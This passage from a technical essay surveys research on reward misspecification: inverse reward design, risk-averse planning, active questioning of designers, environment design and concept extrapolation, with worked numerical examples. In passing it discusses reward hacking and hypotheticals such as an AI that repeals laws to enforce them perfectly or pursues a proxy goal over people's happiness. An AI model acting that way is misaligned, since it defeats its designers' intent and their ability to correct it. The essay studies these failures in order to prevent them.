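One response is to make the planner's caution adjustable. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, compared four planners on 12-by-12 grids. Two used the worst case at each step from 10 or 100 sampled reward functions. The other two subtracted the variance of the reward, multiplied by 1 or by 100, from its average. The multiplier of 1 gave the best balance between reward and certainty. However, while the reward was still uncertain, the robot's safe routes earned much less than the best available. Liampas describes an extreme form of this as "blindness to success", in which the robot stays in places it has classed as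 safe instead of pursuing its goal. He warns that a high enough penalty might even lead a robot to choose an action that is certainly harmful over one that is probably good.

The multiplier of 1 won't suit every task, because variance depends on the scale of the rewards. Across the three lava weights in the park, the direct route has a variance of 66.7, and any multiplier above 0.06 makes the robot go around. Doubling every weight leaves the task unchanged but lowers that threshold to 0.03.

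Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, balance the average return against the conditional value at risk, which is the average over only the worst share of outcomes. In the park, the direct route has an average return of −2 overall and −12 over the worst third of the lava weights. A robot that weights the overall average by λ and the worst-third average by 1 − λ will cross the lava only if λ is above 0.6. Both averages are in units of reward, so doubling all the reward weights would not change this threshold.

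*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to problems with continuous states and actions, which are too large for exact planning. When demonstrations were ambiguous, its agents did better than existing imitation learning methods because they hedged between the possible rewards instead of trying to identify the right one. Both methods learn from demonstrations, but they could presumably also plan with a posterior from inverse reward design.

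Adjusting the planner doesn't reveal whether the red cells are lava or a magic carpet. The designer knows, so a robot that can ask has less need to be cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be key to using the posterior well.

### Missing features and confident mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the true reward, or something close to it, is among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method would probably fail in Lavaland if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell's colour.

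It is easy to see how badly it could fail. On the Lavaland maps, the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. On a screen, yellow is red plus green. If the reward is linear in the colour values, it follows that

worth of lava = worth of target − worth of grass = 1 − (−0.2) = 1.2

Lava would have a higher reward than the target. Caution would not help, because every candidate reward function that ranks the target above grass also gives lava a positive reward. The candidates do not differ on this, so the robot has no sign that anything is wrong. A robot that is missing one feature can therefore be more dangerous than one that is only uncertain.

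Hadfield-Menell described an experiment on this on the AXRP podcast. In each round, a simulated person considered ten actions and told a robot which one to take. The robot could obey, or it could estimate the person's preferences and choose for itself. If its model was missing too many of the features that mattered, a robot that chose for itself could disobey in the first round and generally never recovered. Irrelevant extra features did little harm because the robot eventually ruled them out.

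This suggests including too many features rather than too few, and it supports adding the products of features automatically. But with a larger set of candidates, the robot needs more evidence before it becomes useful, so the extra safety requires the designer to provide more training environments or answer more questions.

Adding features also makes the prior more important. A reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper complained that it did not address how to choose the prior. The complaint is serious because the posterior for lava's reward is the same as the prior. If the prior included only positive values for that reward, even the most cautious planner would walk into the lava.

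### Mistakes about the designer

The likelihood assumes that designers make random errors, with serious ones less likely than slight ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may be systematic. For instance, many of the experts who wrote rewards for the hungry and thirsty creature did not seem to consider how rewards accumulate. If an expert's reward kept the creature at the water, a robot that trusted the expert would conclude that the expert wanted the creature to stay there.

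The robot also has to know which environments the designer checked. Suppose its records wrongly include the park with lava. The proxy gives lava a weight of zero, so it leads the robot across, and the robot would infer that the designer had watched this and approved. With β = 1, the probabilities of lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 would change from one third each to 0.1%, 49.5% and 50.4%, making the robot nearly certain that lava is safe. Engineers using the method therefore need to record what they tested and whether anybody looked at the result.

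Sometimes there is no list of test environments, because the designer only imagined them. Hadfield-Menell said on the AXRP podcast that the robot would then have to estimate what the designer had in mind. He also noted that the model leaves out useful evidence from the designer's choice of test environments. Designers often include a situation because they think it shows something important about the task. A designer who built a test room full of vases probably cares about vases, whatever weight the reward function gives them.

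### Larger problems

Inverse reward design is slow because the robot has to solve planning problems as part of the inference. With 1,000 sampled proxies and ten training environments, it has to solve 10,000 of them before it starts work. This takes little time on a small grid, but if training one agent took a day, it would take about 27 years of computing.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid this by replacing the posterior with a simpler set of candidate reward functions. They reuse the assumption from *Correlated Proxies* that the proxy has some correlation r with the true reward on the states and actions visited by a base policy, which they call the reference policy. The agent learns the policy that does best when an imaginary adversary picks the worst reward function in the set for each policy.

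The adversary's choice has an exact formula, so there is no need to sample proxies. With rewards scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy, the agent maximises

r·E[R] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[R]²)

where E[R] is its average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its distribution of states and actions is from that of the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy divides its time equally among four chores, with proxy rewards of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and r is 0.7. A robot that does only the first chore has an average proxy reward of 1 and a χ² of 3, so its guaranteed reward is 0.7 − 0.71 × √2, or about −0.31, which means it could be doing worse than the reference policy. If it splits its time equally between the first two chores, its average proxy reward is still 1, but χ² falls to 1 and the guaranteed reward rises to 0.7. The robot is hedging between two chores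 with the same proxy reward, much as the robot in Lavaland hedged between its two sensors. The adversary can make the reward for anything the reference policy never does as low as it likes, as it could for lava if the prior put no limit on the reward.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, on a small tomato-watering game, and on language model training. It had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that only penalises distance from the reference policy, and its true reward remained competitive. They also tried a version closer to inverse reward design, which assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This version did best when those features were right. When the true reward used features missing from the proxy, its advantage shrank, while the general version lost very little. These experiments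 support the warning about missing features, and they do so in problems much larger than Lavaland.

These results don't yet show that the method can cope with new situations. The agents trained and ran in the same simulations, and the worst-case scores exclude trajectories that included anything the reference policy had never done. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the software found no such cases, but the researchers suspect it may have missed rare ones. They also have no principled way of choosing r. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

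For language models, *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) computes a posterior over reward weights by comparing an expert model's answers with those of a baseline model on the same prompts. A wide posterior indicates that many different reward functions would explain the behaviour equally well. This method is closer to learning from demonstrations, because its evidence is the model's behaviour rather than a reward function that somebody wrote.

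## Asking the designer about situations not yet tested

A robot that plans for the worst case goes around anything unfamiliar and loses reward whenever the unfamiliar thing turns out to be harmless. The designer could often tell the robot in a few seconds whether the thing is harmless. But designers have limited time, and the robot would learn nothing new from the answers to most questions, so it has to choose its questions well.

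### Comparing two bad flights

Mindermann and colleagues proposed active inverse reward design, which replaces one large design task with a series of small choices. In each query, the agent offers the designer a few reward functions, and the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. The agent then updates its posterior over the true reward, as in inverse reward design.

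The benefit comes from restricting which reward functions the designer can choose. Alice tuned her agent until it bought flight B, a nonstop daytime flight for $7. She will choose a reward function that leads to B if she can, so she only has to compare flight A ($6, with a stop) with flight C ($9, overnight) when those reward functions are left out.

Suppose the agent offers her only two reward functions. Both have a weight of −1 per dollar and ignore stops, but the second adds a bonus of 4 for flying overnight. The first leads to flight A and the second to flight C. Alice wants neither, but A is worth −11 to her and C is worth −12, so she picks the first. If the agent already knows that a stop costs her $5, it can work out a limit on her overnight penalty, o:

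−6 − 5 > −9 − o, so o > 2

This is enough for the agent to choose the right flight for her next trip. The tuned agent bought flight D, an overnight flight for $5, when she would have preferred flight E, a daytime flight for $7. With any overnight penalty above 2, the agent buys E.

A designer who compares ten reward functions in pairs can reveal a complete ranking, which is one of 3,628,800 possibilities, whereas picking the best gives only one of ten possible answers.

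### Choosing the most informative question

The agent picks the query with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term measures how unsure the agent is about what Alice will answer. The second term measures how unsure the agent would still be, on average, if it knew her true reward.

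Suppose the agent thinks Alice's overnight penalty is equally likely to be 0 or 3, and that she always picks the flight she prefers. If she likes two flights equally, she picks at random.

| Choice offered | Answer if the penalty is 0 | Answer if the penalty is 3 | First term | Second term | Gain in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A or B | B | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A or C | C | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
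| Two equally good flights | Either | Either | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without the second term, the agent would rate the last question as highly as the one about A and C, even though the answer to the last question would be pure noise.

Comparing whole reward functions can be hard when they differ in many weights, so Mindermann and colleagues also tried *feature queries*, in which the designer sets one or a few weights and the agent fixes the rest. Alice could move a slider for the overnight weight and watch which flight the agent buys.

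How informative the question is depends heavily on the fixed weights, and a deliberately wrong weight can help. If the agent fixes the stop weight at its correct value of −5, moving the slider switches the top choice between B and C, and Alice only confirms that she likes B. If the agent fixes it at 0, B is never the top choice, and moving the slider switches between A and C.

Searching for the best query takes a lot of computation because there are about 75 million ways to choose five reward functions from a pool of 100. Building the query one reward function at a time takes about 500 evaluations, and in the experiments this worked as well as searching through 10,000 random queries.

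### Tests with simulated designers

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In one, the agent chose among 100 flights, each described by 20 random features. In the other, it moved around a 10-by-10 grid with walls and 20 objects, and the features were its distances to the objects. All the questions were about one training environment, and a program that knew the true reward answered them, with some random errors. The researchers then measured the agent's regret in 100 new environments.

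Large queries were better at first because they quickly identified the best behaviour in the training environment. After about five questions, small queries led to lower regret in new environments than repeatedly offering the complete list of reward functions. By then the agent needed comparisons between poorer options, but a designer shown the complete list keeps choosing the best one. Selecting queries by expected information was much better than selecting them at random, especially later, when a random query was unlikely to address the remaining uncertainty.

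The most surprising result is that feature queries still worked well when the true reward had hundreds of interaction terms but every reward function in the queries was linear. This is possible because the agent learns from which behaviour the designer prefers, regardless of which reward function produced it. If Alice prefers one flight to another partly because of how two features combine, her choice is evidence about that combination, even if neither reward function in the query includes it.

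The agent has to consider interactions between features when it infers the reward. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident but had high regret in new environments.

In most of these experiments, the agent had a list of a million candidate rewards that included the true one, which made the test easier than finding hundreds of weights from scratch. Picking one item from a million takes about 20 bits, or 20 perfectly informative yes-or-no answers. A real designer's reward is unlikely to be on any such list, although a close approximation might be.

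Every question also concerned the same training environment. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like inverse reward design, therefore cannot infer the weight of a feature missing from that environment, such as lava. To learn that weight, the agent would have to show the designer an environment containing lava.

### Proposing new environments

Assisted reward design, developed by He and Dragan, makes the choice of environment part of the question. It works as a loop:

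1. The designer writes a reward function that works in the environments considered so far.
2. The robot updates its posterior over the true reward.
3. It samples candidate environments from a large collection, and estimates how much it would learn from a reward function designed for each one.
4. It shows the designer the most informative environment, and the designer revises the reward function.

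The designer can either write one reward function for all the environments or a separate one for the new environment. To make step 3 manageable, the robot looks only one question ahead and assumes that the designer would answer with the true weights.

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road, among two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, such as speed and closeness to other cars. They used 274,000 development environments and 91,000 deployment environments. In the deployment environments, the other cars started within a narrower band around the robot's car.

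With simulated designers, choosing informative scenes led to significantly lower regret in deployment than two simpler methods, choosing scenes at random and choosing the most difficult ones. Difficulty was defined as the sum of 1/distance over the other cars and cones, so a crowded scene counted as hard.

The researchers then asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards. The experts had ten minutes to get used to the features, then worked through four rounds. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so the researchers counted seven kinds of fault, including collisions, speeding and leaving the road. The reward functions designed with informative scenes led to the fewest faults on average in the deployment environments.

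This is encouraging because real people wrote the reward functions, but the study produced only 36 designs, and all the experts came from the researchers' institution. The seven faults also leave out some bad driving, such as tailgating.

### Why the hardest-looking scenes taught less

A scene is informative if the remaining candidate rewards would lead to different driving in it. Difficult scenes don't always meet this condition. Suppose overtaking saves time worth +3, and the robot is unsure whether the penalty for each unit of closeness to another car is 2 or 5. In a crowded scene where overtaking means three units of closeness, overtaking scores −3 or −12. The robot stays behind with either penalty, so the designer's approval doesn't show which is right. On a quieter road where overtaking means one unit, it scores +1 or −2, so the designer's answer shows which penalty is right.

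He and Dragan saw this pattern in their experiments. The difficult scenes were often repetitive, and earlier revisions of the reward had probably already dealt with their problems. One informative scene was a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward function made the robot's car crash.

In other informative scenes, the car narrowly avoided a collision. None of the seven fault counts would have flagged these scenes, but a designer could see that something was wrong. Searching a simulator for crashes and other violations, which He and Dragan describe as common in industry, would therefore miss some useful cases.

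In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), an algorithm chose among 100 random mazes, and a simulated expert demonstrated the task in each maze it chose. The algorithm often picked mazes that had no solution. With every goal walled off, the expert wandered evenly around the open squares, which showed that no open square was worth more than another.

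This algorithm did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through the mazes did with 100. The advantage depended on some environments being more informative than others. In another test, where every environment gave the same information about the reward, choosing among them carefully made no difference.

### One question in several environments

Liampas combined the two approaches in his risk-averse batch method. The agent collects a batch of environments, selects one set of reward functions to compare, and asks the designer which function is best in each environment. It then carries its posterior into the next batch. While learning, it uses a planner that avoids uncertain rewards.

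He compared this with active inverse reward design on 12-by-12 grids, selecting queries the same way for both. A program again supplied the answers.

| Method | Questions | Environments per question | Answers needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, one environment | About 50 | 1 | About 50 |
| Batches of 5, up to five questions each | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Batches of 5, one question each | 3 | 5 | 15 |
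| Batches of 10, up to three questions each | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The batch versions identified the true reward, while the original method came close to the best performance but never reached it. Liampas thinks this is because one environment often cannot reveal every aspect of a reward function. His computer was too slow to run the original method's better ways of selecting queries, which might have narrowed the gap.

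He also tried asking for one answer per batch, which would save the designer work, but the agent then failed to settle on a reward function. This makes sense, since the best reward function in one environment can be the worst in another.

In a further test, each new batch introduced features that had been zero in all earlier batches. The agent needed about 40 answers from the designer, compared with 30 when all the features were available from the start. While the agent was very uncertain, the cautious planner roughly halved the variance of its reward.

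These features were new to the environments, but each already had a place in the agent's list of weights. The result therefore applies to a robot that meets lava for the first time, but only if the robot already has a lava feature.

### How often an agent can surprise its designer

These experiments don't show how many mistakes an agent might make over a lifetime of new situations, but Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) proved an upper limit on that number in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

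In one model, a person gives an agent a series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward, such as points for parking a car. The person also has background preferences, such as courtesy to other drivers, which are the same in every task but unknown to the agent. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, this counts as a surprise, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour.

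The agent encloses all the background weights that are still possible in an ellipsoid, a stretched ball with one dimension for each of the d features. It acts as if the weights at the centre were correct. After a surprise, the demonstrated behaviour must be better than the agent's own under the true weights, although it was no better under the weights at the centre. This rules out half of the ellipsoid. The agent then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and repeats the process.

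Each surprise shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). The true weights and a small region around them always survive, so the volume cannot shrink forever. The number of surprises M is therefore limited:

M ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

or O(d² log(d/ε)) in the usual notation. The limit holds for any sequence of tasks, including one chosen by an adversary, and nobody has to list the combinations in advance.

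Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and ε is 0.1. With 20 features, the limit is about 4,360 surprises, compared with more than a million combinations. With all 190 pairwise products added, the limit rises to about 564,000. These are worst cases for one algorithm, and an ordinary sequence of tasks would probably cause far fewer surprises. But whatever the algorithm, an adversary can force a number of surprises that grows at least in proportion to d.

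The agent learns much faster if it can choose the tasks. It could find Alice's overnight penalty by asking whether she would fly overnight to save $4 (yes), then $2 (no), and so on, halving the range each time. Amin, Jiang and Singh designed tasks in which one demonstration answers a question like this for every state at once. Four demonstrations are enough to find every weight to within 0.1, however many states there are. The person still has to decide what to do in each state, so with 20 states the four demonstrations involve 80 decisions.

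All of this assumes a known, fixed list of features. Suppose the household robot's list includes vacuuming but not whether the baby is asleep. On Monday the owner demonstrates vacuuming, and on Tuesday, with the baby asleep, demonstrates leaving the vacuum cleaner off. The listed features are identical on both days, so no set of weights fits both demonstrations. The proof relies on the true weights remaining after every cut, but here no true weights exist, so the robot could go on surprising its owner indefinitely.

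The designer can at least tell from a contradiction like this that a feature is missing. If the designer then adds the product of the vacuuming and sleeping-baby features, the limit rises only from about 4,360 to about 4,820.

### Asking before acting

The theorem limits the number of surprises, but not how bad each one is. A self-driving car that learns from a demonstration after every crash would satisfy it. In dangerous situations, the agent needs to ask the designer before it acts.

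*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. The paper proves that, in general, an agent either has to ask constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

The agent can do better under two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be learnable if mistakes were harmless. The second is *local generalisation*, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, with a loss of at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. Under these assumptions, there is an algorithm that asks the mentor less and less often, while its total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, approaches zero.

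*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to environments where the agent's actions can have permanent effects. The paper's algorithm also becomes self-sufficient over time.

Interactions between features make local generalisation less useful. Two flats may differ only in whether the baby is asleep, but call for opposite decisions about vacuuming. The assumption can still hold with a large L, but then an answer about one flat is a poor guide to the other. If the robot cannot detect whether the baby is asleep, it has no basis for asking about one flat and not the other.

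### Whether designers know the answer

In most of these experiments, a program that knew the true reward answered the questions. People are less reliable. Suppose Alice picks the better of two flights with the probabilities that the designer model gives for β = 0.5. She answers the question about A and C correctly 73% of the time if her overnight penalty is 0, and 62% of the time if it is 3. The expected information from her answer falls from 1 bit to about 0.09, so the agent would need roughly ten such answers to replace one reliable one.

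Questions that are easy to answer can be more useful than questions that look ideal in theory. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this with people. Their method samples several possible reward functions from its current probability distribution over them, plans the best route for each, and shows the person the two routes whose comparison would be most informative. It also searches for an environment that makes the routes differ, for example by changing a street's surface from grass to gravel.

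Twenty-five people compared routes for a robot arm carrying a cup across a table and for a delivery robot crossing a town. Each person answered six questions per task with each method. The table shows the median correlation between the learned reward and the intended one, where 1 would be perfect.

| How the method chose the routes | Tabletop | Delivery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
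| Random routes in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Routes based on the average of its current beliefs | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The difference between the first two methods was not statistically significant in the tabletop task. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer. Random routes had been competitive in simulations of the delivery task, but they did not have to reach the destination, and people found them harder to interpret.

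The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics. The study therefore shows that people can apply a preference they are given when comparing two routes. It doesn't test whether they have settled preferences about situations they have never considered.

Designers sometimes don't have an answer for an untested situation, even when they have written detailed rules. Companies that train language models publish specifications, documents that set out how a model should behave and help determine which behaviour training rewards. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated edge cases to look for gaps in these specifications.

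They started from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and had language models write requests that set two of them against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs, with no caveats. The list allows about 5.5 million pairs, of which they sampled 150,000. Including variants that favoured one value or the other, they generated more than 410,000 requests.

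They gave the requests to 12 models and measured how much the answers differed in the values they favoured. This resembles He and Dragan's search for scenes where candidate rewards disagree, but it compares trained models instead of candidate rewards.

Five of the models came from OpenAI and shared one published specification. Three models, including one of these five, judged whether the answers complied with it. All five OpenAI models failed to comply on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, 5.1% of requests where the five disagreed strongly, and 9.7% of requests at the highest level of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues read some of these cases and found principles that contradicted each other, so no answer could have satisfied the specification.

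The judges agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, partly because they interpreted the principles differently, so some of the apparent failures may be the judges' errors. Disagreement between models can also miss gaps, because models with similar training could all make the same mistake. But designers can use it to pick out a small share of the requests to examine, including some where they have not yet decided what they want.

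### The cost of each question

Choosing a good question can take a lot of computation. For each proposal, He and Dragan's method compares 500 candidate reward functions in 64 environments, which means solving 32,000 planning problems. This took about four minutes because their simulator was simple enough to plan hundreds of trajectories at once. Solving the problems one at a time would have taken about three and a half hours, or more than three and a half years if each one required an hour of training.

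Some methods avoid much of this work. Mindermann and colleagues plan once for every reward function in their pool and reuse the results for every question. Villin and colleagues reuse policies their algorithm has already computed to estimate the reward. CRED, however, has to search over environments as well as trajectories. An earlier version of CRED, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), notes that training a policy for each sampled reward can be slow, and suggests training one policy that adapts quickly to different rewards.

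### Combinations the simulator cannot produce

More computation doesn't help if the right environment is missing from the set available for testing. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone with a restricted set of environments can never learn more than they would by trying every environment in it.

Villin and colleagues state this as a theorem about environments outside the available set. The error there has two parts, one of which shrinks as the expert gives more demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, and more demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce it.

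According to He and Dragan, their method works best when the set of situations used in development includes everything the robot will meet after deployment. Their simulator could vary the positions of cars and cones, so the method could propose an awkward arrangement of them but not a wet road.

Designers can add a feature when they see from a scene that one is missing. He and Dragan's method then recomputes the posterior from all the earlier reward designs, with the new feature included. A designer who sees the robot vacuuming beside a cot could therefore correct the reward function without starting again.

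The robot first has to show the designer a scene with a sleeping baby. Liampas suggests building batches from environments that agents encounter in use, and recordings from real homes would include sleeping babies even if nobody had thought to simulate them. But the robot selects scenes by comparing candidate rewards, which depend only on the listed features. If none of those features distinguishes a sleeping baby from an awake one, the robot would select a recording of a sleeping baby only by chance.

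## Extending the designer's concepts to new situations

Planning for the worst case and asking questions both rely on a list of features that keep their meaning. Suppose the household robot has a feature called "asleep", which its software computes from closed eyes, slow breathing and lying still. In the training flat, these signs always went together. In another home, a feverish child lies still with her eyes closed but breathes fast. Even the exact weight on "asleep" doesn't help the robot here, because it is unclear whether the feature applies.

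Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman of the company Aligned AI have developed an account of this problem with several colleagues. According to *Reward splintering for AI design*, most descriptive labels, such as "happiness" or "human being", refer to a set of correlated properties. *Model splintering* occurs when those properties stop being correlated, so that the label no longer clearly applies. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the label to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

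Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, use death as an example. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and always accompanied permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain. A police AI with this definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons. We have since adopted a definition based on brain death, and would have to change it again if doctors learned to rebuild brains.

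A concept can also be extended in more than one way. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says the old idea of temperature led both to the quantity physicists measure and to the study of how hot things feel. How hot something feels can differ from its measured temperature, since a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature.

The choice of how to extend a concept to new situations matters more in a reward function than in a dictionary. *Reward splintering for AI design* asks whether people who cannot form new memories can be truly happy. If a dictionary's definition of happiness excludes them, we need another word for what they feel, but if a reward function uses that definition, the agent can sacrifice their happiness to any other goal.

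### Red furred eggs and blue smooth cubes

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described an imaginary factory that sorts two kinds of object. "Bleggs" are blue, furred and egg-shaped, and "rubes" are red, smooth and cube-shaped. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each rube it puts in a bin and nothing for a blegg. Then a delivery includes red furred eggs and blue smooth cubes.

| Candidate reward | Rube | Blegg | Red furred egg | Blue smooth cube |
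| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 for cube-shaped | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ½ for red, ½ for smooth | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 1 for smooth, 1 for cube-shaped, −1 for red | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Any three weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly. This is the same difficulty as with the dirty mugs, and inverse reward design could represent it if the designer had listed colour, texture and shape as features. But a designer who thinks of a rube as one thing may have listed only "rube".

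The right way to extend a concept may also depend on why people use it. In Yudkowsky's example, rubes contain the metal palladium and bleggs contain vanadium. If the factory sorts them to get the palladium, the robot should open a few of the new objects to check for it and ignore their colour and shape. *Reward splintering for AI design* similarly suggests looking at why a concept matters to people. We value happiness as an inner state, so if smiles no longer match feelings, the reward should depend on the feelings.

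Candidates that disagree are a problem only if the disagreement affects what the agent should do. *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes a measure of this, which we can write as

D = Σ wᵢ V(Rᵢ) − V(Σ wᵢ Rᵢ)

V(R) is the highest expected total the agent could get if R were its reward function. The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for candidates that are simple and fit the training data well. Suppose the robot can pick up one object and gives equal weight to two candidates, "red" and "cube-shaped". If it must choose between a red furred egg and a blue smooth cube, it could score 1 under either candidate alone but only ½ under their average, so D is ½. If there is also an ordinary rube, which is both red and cube-shaped, the robot can score 1 under the average too, so D is 0 and it can take the rube without settling whether the word means "red" or "cube-shaped". When D passes some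 threshold, the agent should ask or become more cautious.

Splintering can also expose an interaction between features that never appeared together in training. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes an AI that works as both a police officer and a social worker. In training, it earned reward for enforcing the law in some cases and for making people happy in others, but no case involved both. The training data therefore don't determine the reward when enforcing the law makes somebody unhappy. The broader concept of the programmers' approval might help. If the AI works out that they approved of both things, it can consider what they would approve of when the two conflict.

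The agent's own actions can also break up a concept. During training, this AI could not change the law. If it later gained that power, it could enforce the law perfectly by repealing most of it. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests extra caution when a previously fixed property comes to depend on the agent's choices.

### Generating the candidates

In the proposed procedure, the agent first generates several reward functions that fit the training data but differ outside it. It then either asks a person to choose one or maximises a cautious mix of them.

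Armstrong told AXRP that the first stage is one of the bigger challenges. Suppose an AI has learned from videos of happy people. If it already treats both making people happy and making more videos of happy people as possible goals, most of the problem is solved, because the right goal is among its candidates.

Far too many candidates fit. Armstrong's example is a set of pictures that show either a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit would also separate the two groups. New pictures, even unlabelled ones, narrow down the candidates. If they show a zero above a one, the useful candidates are the top digit and the bottom digit. If they show digits made of mismatched halves, other candidates become useful.

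*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee et al., 2023) turned this idea into a method for image and text classifiers. The method trains several classifiers that fit the labelled data but disagree on new, unlabelled data, then picks one using a small amount of extra information, such as a few labels.

Aligned AI's version is the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe how it works for classifiers that answer yes or no:

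1. Train two classifiers on the labelled data.
2. Run both on the new data and find the examples on which they are most likely to disagree.
3. Train them to disagree more confidently on those examples, while still fitting the labelled data.
4. Repeat with the updated classifiers.

The classifiers need to differ on only some of the new data, so they can still give the same labels to ordinary rubes and bleggs. But the user has to assume a minimum share of new examples on which the concepts differ. Daniels and colleagues tested this on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where the background usually matches the bird. On the hardest combination of bird and background, ordinary training was 51.1% accurate. ACE was 70.9% accurate when the assumed minimum was a half, but only 53.9% accurate when it was a tenth.

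Daniels and colleagues suggest a way to estimate this share from the data, though they describe their threshold as somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* studied earlier methods of this kind and found them highly sensitive to the distribution of the data. For the household robot, recordings without a sleeping baby would therefore probably not lead to a candidate reward that depends on one.

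### What a cautious mix does

If nobody is available to choose, the agent can combine the candidates. Armstrong suggests adding their logarithms:

log R₁ + log R₂

Suppose the AI that learned from videos has ten hours to spend. R₁ gives 1 point for each hour of making people happy, and R₂ gives 3 points for each hour of making videos of happy people.

| Hours on people | Hours on videos | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ + R₂ | log R₁ + log R₂ |
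| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | −∞ |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 4.03 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 4.32 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 | −∞ |

An AI that maximises the plain sum of the candidates' scores makes only videos. If it maximises the sum of the scores' logarithms instead, it splits its time equally and achieves half of the best possible score whichever candidate is right. This happens because going from 1 point to 2 adds as much to a logarithm as going from 10 to 20, and a score of zero under either candidate is infinitely bad.

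The units don't matter either. If R₂ gave 300 points per hour instead of 3, the last column would rise by the same amount in every row with a finite value, so the best split would still be five hours each. Planning for the worst case does depend on the units. It favours 7.5 hours on people in the table, but would favour almost all ten after the change of units.

However, the best plan depends on where the zero point is set. Suppose R₁ also counts 10 points for people who would be happy anyway. The AI now maximises log(10 + hours on people) + log(3 × hours on videos), and the best plan is to spend all ten hours on videos. Somebody therefore has to choose what counts as zero, just as worst-case planning requires somebody to choose a reference point.

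The mix also becomes weaker as the number of candidates grows. With ten candidates that each need a share of the time, people would get one hour out of ten. The mix helps only if something has already removed most of the silly candidates.

The mix fails completely when the candidates are direct opposites. Suppose the household robot is unsure whether its owner wants the vacuum cleaner on or off during the baby's one-hour nap. If R₁ counts minutes with it on and R₂ counts minutes with it off, half an hour of vacuuming scores highest under the mix, but this wakes the baby and leaves half the flat dirty. Armstrong accepts this limitation and calls the mix a placeholder rather than a full method.

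Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, argued that it is always possible to find opposing goals that fit the same behaviour. Suppose Filan wants a high bank balance. Everything he has done so far fits the goal of always having a high balance. It also fits the goal of having a high balance only until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that grows every day, reaches a length it has not yet reached, and a low balance after that.

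Armstrong replied that we should treat a sudden, unexplained reversal of values like a sudden reversal in the laws of nature, and ignore the possibility unless we have specific evidence for it. He also argued that odd candidates tend to cancel out. For example, if one candidate stops valuing human life tomorrow and another values it twice as much, their average is today's value. But they cancel only if they are spread evenly around the old value. If the only two candidates are "as before" and "the exact opposite", the average is zero. The cancellation therefore depends on the prior, as it did in inverse reward design, although a preference for simple candidates would remove most of these reversals.

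### The coin game again

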